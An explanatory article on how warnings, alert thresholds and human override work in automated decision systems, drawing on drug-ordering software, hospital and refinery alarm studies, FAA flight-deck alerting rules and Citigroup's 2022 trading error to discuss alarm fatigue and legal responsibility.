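# Warning signals and human override in automated decision systems: safety and legal responsibility

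## What warnings and human override do in an automated decision

An automated decision system is software or a machine that makes, recommends or carries out a decision, with or without a person confirming it. Hospitals use these systems to check prescriptions, banks to trade, and public offices to assess claims, and manufacturers build them into cars and aircraft. They usually have two safeguards. A warning signals to the person in charge that the system has detected a hazard, an error or low confidence, and an override lets that person overrule the system. If a patient or passenger is harmed and the log shows that the person in charge ignored a warning, that person's responsibility still depends in part on how the two safeguards work together.

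### One drug order

Suppose a doctor orders amoxicillin, a penicillin antibiotic, for a patient with pneumonia. The hospital's ordering software compares the order with the patient's record, finds an entry that reads "penicillin allergy" and shows a warning. The doctor asks the patient about it and learns that the recorded allergy was an upset stomach at age six. She picks a reason from a menu and confirms the order. The software stores the time, the warning, her name and the reason.

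The doctor is the operator, the person who uses or supervises the system at the time of the decision. In other settings the operator is a nurse, a driver or a trader. The provider is the company that developed the software and placed it on the market (for a physical product, the usual word is "maker"). The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use and usually employs the operator. The message is a warning, though hospital staff would call it an "alert", or an "alarm" if it came from a bedside monitor.

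Her confirmation is an override. A person overrides a system by disregarding, reversing or stopping what it decided, or by proceeding despite its warning. She could confirm because the software had put up only a soft block, which the operator can override. If the hospital had set a hard block, which the operator cannot override, the software would have refused penicillins to every patient with that entry, and she would have had to correct the record first or choose another drug.

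This warning was mistaken, and it matters how many others are. A warning's positive predictive value is the share of such warnings that are correct. If 10 out of every 100 penicillin warnings on the ward concern a true allergy, the value is 10%, and a doctor who overrides all 100 will be right 90 times and dangerously wrong 10 times. People tend to pay less attention after many false or unimportant warnings, which is called alert fatigue. Automation bias is the opposite problem, a tendency to rely on a system's output, or on the absence of a warning, without adequate checking. A doctor shows this bias if the record lacks a real allergy and she assumes the drug is safe because no warning appears.

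The stored entry covers only the last step of this process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and describes an auditable chain from the source data through each of them to the action and its effect. For the amoxicillin order, such a chain would include the old allergy entry, the rule that matched it and the dose the nurse finally gave. A log that holds only the doctor's confirmation omits most of the information she had when deciding.

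### Two kinds of override

A second patient on the same ward is a girl who weighs 18 kilograms. Someone has typed her weight in pounds, 40, into a field meant for kilograms, so the software proposes more than twice the correct dose. The doctor notices and enters the right dose.

Both acts are overrides, but they serve opposite functions. With the girl's dose, the doctor was the safeguard and prevented an injury by overruling the system. With the amoxicillin, the warning was the safeguard against the doctor's own decision, and she overrode it. That would have caused an injury if the allergy had been real. Overruling a system can also cause harm, if a doctor replaces a correct dose with a wrong one, and overriding a needless warning can let a patient who is not allergic receive a good antibiotic. Still, the typical danger differs, so the two kinds of override need different remedies. Making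 every override quick and easy helps a doctor correct a wrong dose, but it also makes it easier to dismiss a warning about a true allergy.

The distinction also changes what an investigator asks after an accident: why nobody overruled the system's wrong decision, or why somebody went ahead despite its correct warning. A hospital's overall "override rate" can't help answer either question because it counts overruled decisions and overridden warnings together.

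### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

The doctor in both examples approves each decision, and no drug reaches the patient until she acts. In other jobs, doing nothing has a different effect. An anaesthetist may monitor a pump that adjusts a sedative by itself and step in if the patient's breathing slows, but the pump's decisions go ahead unless the anaesthetist intervenes. A pharmacy committee may review last month's orders and change the settings, which is too late to help the patients concerned but may help later ones.

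Law and policy often group these jobs under human oversight, the legal requirement that people can understand, monitor, overrule and stop a system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act imposes this duty for high-risk systems, but it does not yet apply as of December 2026. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign people to and train them for. The paper distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which a designer watches for declining accuracy over many cases and retrains the model, and compliance oversight, in which a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. According to the paper, overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have enough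 control to carry it out.

Automated systems also differ in how much of the work they take over. An early scale by Sheridan and Verplank ranked automation on ten levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead divided it into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each function to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The software that checked the amoxicillin order does nearly all of the acquiring and analysing but leaves the choice and the confirmation to the doctor, while the self-adjusting pump does most of the work in all four. The paper proposes choosing a level mainly by its effect on human performance, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can give the operator new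 coordination work. Reliability and the severity of a bad outcome are secondary criteria. The scheme describes systems better than it predicts how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

Monitoring may be the hardest of the three jobs to do well, though it looks like the lightest. A passage on such work from the National Academies Press describes an operator who rarely has to make an important intervention, can't predict when one will be needed, and sometimes has only seconds to act. The operator must then absorb a great deal of information and reason well about it, at high stakes. Partly automated cars put ordinary drivers in that position. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf point out in *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance on self-driving vehicles, that Tesla's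 Autopilot relies on the driver to stay vigilant while the car does most of the driving, and they ask whether an average driver can do that. Some more automated cars don't require constant watching and instead issue a transition demand, a timed request that the person in the car take control. Bloomfield and colleagues cite research suggesting that a buffer of eight to ten seconds is enough for a driver to do so comfortably.

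They add a less obvious difficulty with the safety drivers in test vehicles. Engineers correct the faults that these drivers catch, so the remaining faults are increasingly ones that drivers do not easily catch. The human safeguard can therefore weaken while the car improves.

### The two purposes of a warning

A warning gives someone a chance to prevent harm and, if harm occurs, serves as evidence of what that person knew. The same line of text on a doctor's screen serves both purposes, and wording that works well for one may work poorly for the other.

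A provider of drug warnings may have to explain in court why it left out a rare interaction, but adding four hundred trivial ones causes it almost no trouble, because doctors are the ones who must click through them. The same incentive encourages vague wording. "Possible reaction; consult the full prescribing information and use clinical judgement" protects the provider from blame for nearly any outcome but gives the doctor nothing to act on. A specific warning, such as "Stopped breathing after amoxicillin, March 2024", gives her a reason to cancel the order.

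The two purposes do not always conflict. The second message is also the better evidence, because a doctor who confirms an order beneath it can hardly claim that she did not know. The purposes conflict mainly over how many warnings to show and how broad to make them, because an author who wants legal protection has reason to add warnings even when a reader who wants help needs most of them removed.

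The evidence is also limited, because a log entry proves only that the software displayed a message and that someone pressed a key. The doctor who questioned her patient leaves the same entry as a colleague who misread the message, or one who dismissed it unread because it was the fortieth that morning. A driver who never notices a transition demand leaves a record of a warning and no response, which looks much like deliberate refusal. The word "ignored" covers all of these cases, although some of these people are much more to blame than others.

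### Why safety engineers put warnings last

Engineers who design machinery treat warnings as the measure to use when better ones have run out. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the order in its general standard for machine design, ISO 12100. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of that standard, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and tells the designer to deal with it in three steps, in a fixed sequence:

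1. Inherently safe design, which changes the machine so that the hazard disappears or shrinks. This is the only step that can eliminate a hazard.
2. Safeguarding, which puts a guard or protective device between the hazard and the person. Complementary measures such as emergency stops belong here too.
3. Information for use, which covers signals, written warnings and the instruction handbook. It describes the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the other measures.

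The draft states that information for use "shall not be a substitute" for the first two steps, because a safe design is likely to stay safe, whereas people can defeat even a good guard and may not follow information. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), an earlier edition, gave the same reason in almost the same words, so the ranking does not depend on the outcome of the revision. That revision is unfinished. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a listing by the German standards institute, shows a further draft that was open for public comment until 14 September 2026.

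The United States National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) uses a similar order for workplaces. Its *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks eliminating the hazard first, followed by substituting something safer, engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, administrative controls such as training, and finally protective equipment. The first three rank higher because they need little human action, while the last two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. The list does not name warnings, but by NIOSH's reasoning they belong near the bottom, because a warning has no effect until somebody reads it and acts.

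ISO's draft was designed for machines with moving parts that can physically injure people, and NIOSH's scheme was designed for hazards to workers, but their reasoning applies fairly well to prescribing software. A hospital that keeps a dangerous concentrate off the ward has removed the hazard there. A hard block on a dose that no patient could survive works like a guard. A soft block is closer to the third step, because its effect depends on the doctor's response.

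This doesn't mean that every soft block should become a hard one. According to ISO's draft, unreliable guards encourage people to try to defeat them, and a guard that people must often open is likely to be left off. A hard block that kept firing on childhood stomach upsets recorded as allergies would teach doctors to delete allergy entries, including true ones. A stop button also depends on people. It is classed with the safeguards, but someone has to press it, and often only a warning will prompt them to.

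Under this ranking, the first question in assigning responsibility is whether the designer could have removed or guarded against the hazard but chose to warn about it instead. The operator's conduct comes second. ISO's draft counts proper information as part of the designer's contribution to safety, but notes that the measures it recommends work only if the user carries them out. A designer who relies on a warning therefore leaves part of the protection to the user.

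### Who "the operator" is

The word "operator" can mean a person or a company. Here it means the individual at the controls. In everyday speech, an airline or a bus company is also an operator, and in the European Union's AI Act, whose definitions already apply as of December 2026, the word covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors. The word "user" is also ambiguous. ISO's draft lists "machine users" twice, once as employers and once as employees.

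In another version of the amoxicillin example, the allergy is real, the doctor clicks past the warning, and the patient nearly dies. The hospital had switched on every optional alert in the software and knew from its own logs that doctors dismissed almost all of them. "The operator ignored the warning" is true of both the doctor and the hospital, but in different ways. The doctor dismissed one message that she had only a few seconds to consider, while the hospital had months of evidence that its warnings were not working and the authority to change them. Deciding whether one of them is responsible therefore does not settle whether the other is.

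Confusing the two usually harms the individual more, because her name is in the log. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. Bloomfield and colleagues, drawing on analyses of road accidents, note that failures commonly blamed on human error may stem from a designer's wrong assumptions about what people can do. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.

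## How a system decides when to warn

The software in the amoxicillin example warned because an entry in the record matched a rule. Most warning systems have to make an estimate instead. A heart monitor estimates whether a rhythm is dangerous, and a car estimates whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian. Such a system turns its measurements into a score and warns when it reaches a threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and the choice largely determines how many of the operator's warnings will be false.

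### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

Engineers and psychologists analyse the decision to warn with signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s. Each case either contains a hazard or doesn't, and the system either warns or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Hazard present | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| System warns | Hit | False alarm |
| System stays silent | Miss | Correct silence |

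The hit rate is the share of hazardous cases in which the system warns, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which it warns. The false-alarm rate differs from the share of warnings that are false, which can be over 90% even when the false-alarm rate is 2%.

*Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration* reports on 1,529 patients in general hospital wards. A system computed a safety index from their vital signs, and the researchers counted every minute with an index of 3 or more as alarming. These made up 51,842 of about ten million minutes, or 0.5%. Sixty-eight of the patients died, had emergency surgery or went to intensive care. Lowering the threshold to 2 could only have added alarming minutes, both for those 68 patients and for the other 1,461.

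The trade-off exists because the scores of safe and hazardous cases overlap. Suppose the scores of safe cases follow a bell curve centered on 0, the scores of hazardous cases follow one centered on 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 2, the system catches 50% of the hazards and flags about 2% of the safe cases. Lowering the threshold to 1 catches 84% of the hazards but flags 16% of the safe cases. Lowering it to 0 catches 98% of the hazards but flags half of the safe cases.

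Moving the threshold therefore trades misses for false alarms. To reduce both, a designer has to move the two curves further apart, for example by using a better sensor or adding a second measurement. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how good the detector is regardless of the threshold.

### The cost of each mistake

Where the threshold should go depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability of harm in a particular case, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. A warning is a mistake only if the case is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Silence is a mistake only if the case is hazardous, so its expected cost is p × C_M. Warning is the cheaper choice when p × C_M is greater than (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to:

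p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should warn whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1%. Of 100 cases just above that threshold, about 99 will be safe. Most warnings can therefore be false even when the designer has weighed the two errors correctly, so a high share of false warnings doesn't by itself prove that the design is bad.

The formula doesn't specify whose costs to count. A provider of drug warnings bears almost none of the cost of a needless warning, so its C_FA is close to zero, which makes its best threshold close to zero too. The hospital pays for the doctor's time, so its threshold should be higher. Each can truthfully claim that its threshold minimises its own expected costs.

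### How many warnings are correct

The positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are correct. It depends on how common the hazard is, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Correct warnings, as a share of all cases, equal the hazard's frequency times the hit rate. False warnings, as a share of all cases, equal the frequency of safe cases times the false-alarm rate. The positive predictive value is the first share divided by the sum of the two.

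If a hazard occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, there are 100 hazards in 100,000 cases. A detector that catches 99% of hazards and has a false-alarm rate of 2% would warn about 99 of them, and would also warn in 1,998 of the 99,900 safe cases. About 4.7% of the 2,097 warnings would be correct (the positive predictive value), so an operator would have to check about 21 warnings to find one real hazard. Clinical researchers call this figure, 1 divided by the positive predictive value, the number needed to evaluate.

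Catching the last missed hazard would hardly change the result, because it would add only one correct warning to the 2,097. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% raises the predictive value to about 33%. The table compares the two ways to do this, which have different consequences, and gives the weighted total of errors for each, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 99. The third row again assumes bell-shaped scores.

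| 100,000 cases, 100 hazards | Misses | False alarms | Correct share of warnings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 100 | 0 | – | 9,900 |
| Detector with a 2% false-alarm rate | 1 | 1,998 | 4.7% | 2,097 |
| Same detector, higher threshold | 6.7 | 200 | 32% | about 860 |
| Better detector, 0.2% false-alarm rate | 1 | 200 | 33% | about 300 |

Even the system whose warnings are 95% false is far better than no system. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold is too low. Raising it would prevent about 1,800 false alarms and add fewer than six misses. A designer could defend the lower threshold only by arguing that a miss is several hundred times as bad as a false alarm.

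The predictive value also changes with the setting. In a clinic where 1 case in 100 is hazardous, about 33% of warnings from the detector with the 2% false-alarm rate are correct, instead of 4.7%. Even accurate test results from a provider's trial in a specialist hospital may therefore be a poor guide to how often warnings will be correct in a general hospital.

False-alarm rates mean little unless one knows how often the system makes a decision. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* calculates the daily number of false alarms for a wearable heart monitor with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%, compared with 14% for a version without a motion sensor. A patient's heart beats about 100,000 times a day, so a monitor that judged each beat separately would still raise about 4,700 false alarms daily. The paper estimates that waiting for five abnormal beats in a row would cut that number by about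 90%, but the monitor would then respond later and couldn't report episodes shorter than five beats.

### What false warnings do to later ones

The cost rule treats each case separately, so it ignores alert fatigue. Experiments and prescribing records both provide evidence of this fatigue. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), a nurse from one of the Swedish departments studied compared the alarms there to the boy who cried wolf.

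This effect can make a more sensitive system less safe. Suppose a ward's software shows 100 warnings a week, 10 of them correct, and the doctors act on 9 of those 10. The hospital then lowers the threshold, which adds 200 warnings, 2 of them correct. If the doctors now act on only 60% of the 12 correct warnings, they prevent about 7 injuries a week instead of 9. The log will show that the software detected two more hazards and that the doctors ignored about five correct warnings instead of one. An investigator who reads only the log may blame the doctors for a decline that began with the hospital's new threshold.

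In principle, C_FA can include the damage a false alarm does to later responses. If that raises C_FA from 1 to 5, the threshold moves from 1% to about 4.8%. In practice, nobody knows the right figure. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) note in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* that researchers have not established whether a higher predictive value reduces alarm fatigue, although many expect it to.

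Some designers therefore start from the number of warnings that staff can handle. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that the clinical team agree on an "alert budget" before anyone trains the model. In its example, a model scores each patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit six times a day, producing 120 scores. If 5% of these scores trigger a warning, staff get six alerts a day, and at a predictive value of 20%, about five of the six need no action. A team that will accept at most two alerts a day, and wants at least one in three to be useful, needs an alert rate of no more than 1.7% and a predictive value of at least 33%. If the model can't meet both requirements, the unit shouldn't deploy it, however well it ranks patients by risk.

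An alert budget protects staff attention, but a budget that is comfortable for staff, such as two alerts a day, may still leave most deteriorating patients unflagged. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* addresses this by giving competing models the same budget per occupied bed and comparing how many of the observations before a cardiac arrest each one flags. The paper counts one alarm for each eight-hour block in which the score reaches the threshold, but a nurse could hear several alerts in that block if the hospital's system doesn't mute repeats.

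### Graded warnings

A single threshold discards information, because a case with a 2% chance of harm can produce the same warning as one with a 90% chance. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested a multi-level display. Their participants did a tracking task while judging whether a set of numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was, using colour or synthetic speech. The graded displays could help people divide their attention between the tasks and make better decisions, without necessarily adding to their mental load. Because this was a laboratory study with a simulated monitor, it supports the principle of graded warnings better than it supports any particular number of levels.

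Hospital monitors have graded alarms too, but the grades usually reflect how serious the condition would be if it were real. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco for 31 days. A stopped heart set off a continual series of three beeps, ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers) set off two beeps, and an irregular beat produced only text. According to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, the accuracy of the six types of rhythm alarm the researchers checked ranged from 68.7% for ventricular fibrillation to 3.3% for ventricular bradycardia. The two beeps therefore didn't tell a nurse that a ventricular bradycardia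 alarm had only about a 1 in 30 chance of being correct.

Differences of this size make a monitor's overall accuracy easy to misread. *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring* compares a new patch-based heart monitor with a hospital's standard one. A physician judged 1 of the new system's 365 top-priority alarms to be false, against 8 of 20 for the standard monitor. But 361 of the new system's correct alarms were for a single condition, an extremely fast but otherwise normal rhythm. For other conditions, the new system was right in 3 of 4 alarms and the standard monitor in 3 of 10. The new system may well be better, but there were too few of these alarms to tell by how much.

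### Warnings based on a model's confidence

The cost rule works only if p is a true probability, and a model's output may not be one. In a well-calibrated model, about 1% of the cases rated at 1% turn out to be hazardous. If the real figure is 5%, a system with a 1% threshold can fail to warn in cases about five times as likely to be hazardous as the designer intended. A model can have this fault even if it ranks every case in the right order.

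Calibration matters even more when a system uses a model's own confidence to decide when to show a warning such as "low confidence, please check". The warning will not appear when the model is confidently wrong. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) put expert-level questions to leading language models and asked for a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer. The models got most of the answers wrong while usually reporting high confidence, and their calibration errors exceeded 70 percentage points. A warning set to appear below 50% confidence would seldom have appeared. The researchers had chosen questions that earlier models failed, which makes overconfidence look worse than it would be on ordinary work, and newer models answer far more of them correctly.

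Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace part of the problem to scoring. Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average if it guesses. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 90% the deduction is nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. This applies the cost rule to the decision whether to answer.

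A deployer can check a model's confidence scores itself instead of relying on the provider's figures. A hospital, for example, can group its own past cases by the confidence the model reported and count how often the model was right in each group. It needs to repeat the check when its mix of patients or the model changes.

### Limits on industrial alarms

Operators of refineries and chemical plants have numerical limits for alarms, set out in the American standard ISA-18.2 and in EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of engineering users. Neither is a statute. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their targets for a single operator console:

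| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Alarms by priority | about 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | – |

An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The average of one alarm per ten minutes is based on an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. The centre bases these figures on the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191, and advises smaller plants and other industries to adjust them. EEMUA published a fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024.

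Real plants have far exceeded the limits. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators dealt with at least 300 or 400 alarms a day. After one incident, investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

At Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, an alarm flood preceded the explosion of 24 July 1994. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reported in its information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000) that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or 25 a minute. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists other causes: a control valve that was shut while the control system showed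 it as open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

The alarms in a flood may also all be correct. One blocked valve can push the level, pressure and flow in several vessels past their alarm thresholds. The alarms would then have excellent predictive value, but the operators would still struggle to find the valve. The IChemE Safety Centre describes a common form of this problem, in which a plant shows the cause of a fault and its effects as separate alarms of similar priority.

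Average alarm rates also hide alarm floods. Spread over a 30-day month, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would add only about 0.06 alarms per ten minutes to the average. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when they would be most useful. A company that gives an investigator only its average rate therefore leaves out how its alarm system performed during the upset.

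### Counting hospital alarms

Hospitals have no equally settled limit, and their alarm counts are high. Audible alarms at UCSF averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. That exceeds the industrial target for a whole console, though a nurse at a bedside and an operator at a console do different work. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* found about 123 alarms per bed per day in two regular intensive care units, and 142 and 157 in two set up for the pandemic. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) counted alarms from blood-oxygen monitors on newborns at a hospital in Nairobi. The studies counted different things, and most did not try to determine which alarms were false.

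| Study | Setting | Alarms counted | Were they false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew and colleagues | 461 adults in intensive care, 31 days | 2,558,760, including silent text messages; 381,560 audible | 88.8% of 12,671 rhythm alarms checked |
| Johansson and colleagues | Three emergency departments, two months | 396,011, of which 339,961 technical, such as a loose electrode | Not assessed |
| Masabo and colleagues | 49 newborns, 16,212 hours | 565,413, audible or visual | Not assessed; 87% lasted 30 seconds or less |

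Drew and colleagues defined "false" strictly. Four nurse scientists compared each of the 12,671 alarms with the recorded signals. They classed an alarm for a stopped heart as false if, for instance, any of seven electrical recordings still showed a heartbeat, or if the blood pressure had not dropped at the same moment. The 88.8% applies to six types of rhythm alarm in one hospital in 2013, not to all 2.5 million alarms.

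A true alarm may still call for no treatment. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, 93% recorded episodes too short to need any. Many researchers therefore ask whether an alarm was "actionable". An international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, uses that word for an alarm that staff would be expected to act on within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's decline. Klopfenstein and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* puts the share of alarms that were not actionable at 72% to 99%.

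The choice of definition can greatly change the result. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes a study by Lawless in which staff in a children's intensive care unit classified 2,176 alarms over a week. They judged 68% to be false and attributed another 26% to their own handling of the patient or equipment. Only 5% led to a change in treatment. One could accurately report that two-thirds of that week's alarms were false or that about 95% were unimportant.

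The term "actionable" can mislead when someone has to decide who was at fault. To label millions of past alarms automatically, Klopfenstein and colleagues count an alarm as actionable if staff changed the patient's medication or breathing support soon afterwards. If an exhausted nurse misses a true alarm and nobody treats the patient, this method would count the alarm as non-actionable. A hospital could then cite that classification as proof that the alarm had not mattered.

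Much of the burden comes from settings that a hospital can change. On the monitors at UCSF, the factory setting for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, was a silent message. The hospital had changed it to a beep, and Drew and colleagues list patients with persistent atrial fibrillation among the causes of excessive alarms. In Nairobi, the upper oxygen limit was 96%, which was also the median reading, so over 40% of readings were above it. The study protocol recommended switching that limit off for babies not receiving extra oxygen, but staff did not do so consistently. Staff in the Swedish departments told Johansson and colleagues that thresholds needed to be adapted to each patient but rarely were. Nurses there were allowed to change the thresholds, but no one was specifically assigned to watch the central monitors, and almost everyone interviewed thought the whole team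 was responsible for the alarms.

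## How a warning must be shown to be read

A well-chosen threshold only makes a warning appear at the right time. The operator still has to notice the warning, understand it and know how to respond. To respond, the operator needs to know what is wrong, how serious it is, how certain the system is, what to do and how much time there is to act.

For the girl whose weight someone typed in pounds instead of kilograms, the ordering software could show the doctor "Dose alert: check weight". A more useful message would be "Weight entered today: 40 kg. Last month: 18 kg. If today's figure is wrong, this dose is more than double the correct one. Weigh her again before the first dose." This gives the doctor the suspected error, the reason for suspecting it, the likely consequence, the remedy and a deadline. But it takes longer to read, and if the software showed such a message for every small discrepancy,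 the doctor would soon stop paying attention. A deadline also helps only if the warning comes early enough to meet it, which the alert in the fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018 did not.

### Urgency levels on the flight deck

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes much of this list a design requirement for large airliners in *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022). The rule took effect on 3 January 2011. CustomsMobile's *14 CFR 25.1322*, a copy of the regulations checked for updates in February 2026, shows no later amendment, so the rule should still be in force as of December 2026.

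Under the rule, an alert must give pilots the information they need to identify the problem and decide what to do about it, if anything. Pilots must be able to detect and understand the alert in all foreseeable conditions, including when several alerts occur at once, and the alert must stop when the problem ends. The FAA uses "alert" for any such signal and "warning" for only the most urgent level.

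| Level | Pilots must know | Pilots must respond | Colour | Senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | At least two |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow | At least two |
| Advisory | Not necessarily at once | Possibly later | Any except red or green | Usually one |

Manufacturers must limit the use of red, amber and yellow on the flight deck for anything other than alerts, so that the colours keep their meaning. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), non-binding guidance on how to comply, adds a top rank for time-critical warnings, such as those for dangerous wind changes or approaching ground. A general alarm light would delay the pilots by making them look elsewhere for the cause, so the guidance recommends a distinct voice message or tone for each of these conditions, with its own display in front of each pilot. The voice message "pull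 up", for example, conveys both the urgency and the action.

The guidance also covers when to leave out an alert. If one of several sensors fails, the pilots may not need to know, but if a system's only sensor fails, they should get an alert. A manufacturer may have to change an alert's rank depending on the phase of flight.

The rule does not grade alerts by certainty, so a red light means that the pilots must act now, however likely the alert is to be false. Designers must instead prevent unnecessary alerts, which add to workload and can cause alert fatigue, according to the FAA's guidance. This approach suits faults that a sensor can measure reliably, but it suits medical software less well because a doctor needs to see the probability as well as the urgency.

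Pilots can silence the sound and light of most genuine warnings once they have acknowledged them. They also need a way to silence an alert caused by a fault in the alerting system if the alert interferes with flying. The rule requires that this control be hard to operate by accident or by "habitual reflexive action", and that the flight deck clearly show that the alert is off.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

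On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click, and the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. Two British regulators investigated, and each published its findings in a *Final Notice* (2024): the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks.

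The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. A tool for building such orders was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order system. The screen had one field for the order's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of orders for 349 stocks in 13 countries, worth $444 billion in total.

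The trader then checked a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. That looked like the expected figure, and the trader clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader didn't check them. An empty field would have been safer, because it would not have appeared to confirm that the order was correct.

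At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warning messages. It showed 18 at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The list mixed hard blocks with soft ones. One soft block had detected that the whole basket exceeded a $100 million limit, but without price data it displayed only that the total value "cannot be found". According to the PRA, the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom to see even that message. The window had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override without scrolling through the list.

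A final confirmation box then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". This message was short and contained the crucial number, so the length of the earlier list can't be the whole explanation. The law firm Linklaters suggests in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* that traders may have learned from the interface, over time, to dismiss warnings without reading them. That habit could have carried over to the confirmation box, although neither regulator tested the idea.

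The FCA traces what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the electronic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

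The PRA counts 65 hard-block messages among the 711, whereas the FCA counts 58 stopped orders. An order could produce two messages by exceeding both hard limits, which were $2 billion and 200 million shares for a single stock. That would explain the difference, but neither regulator confirms it. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion, and the FCA's total of $255 billion also includes seven orders that the electronic trading system refused because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. Those seven orders also explain why $196 billion left the order system but only $189 billion reached the algorithm.

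Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had used one since May 2013. By 2022 that limit was $4 billion, and this basket was 111 times as large. The FCA and the PRA concluded that such a block would have stopped the whole order, regardless of how much attention the trader paid to the pop-up.

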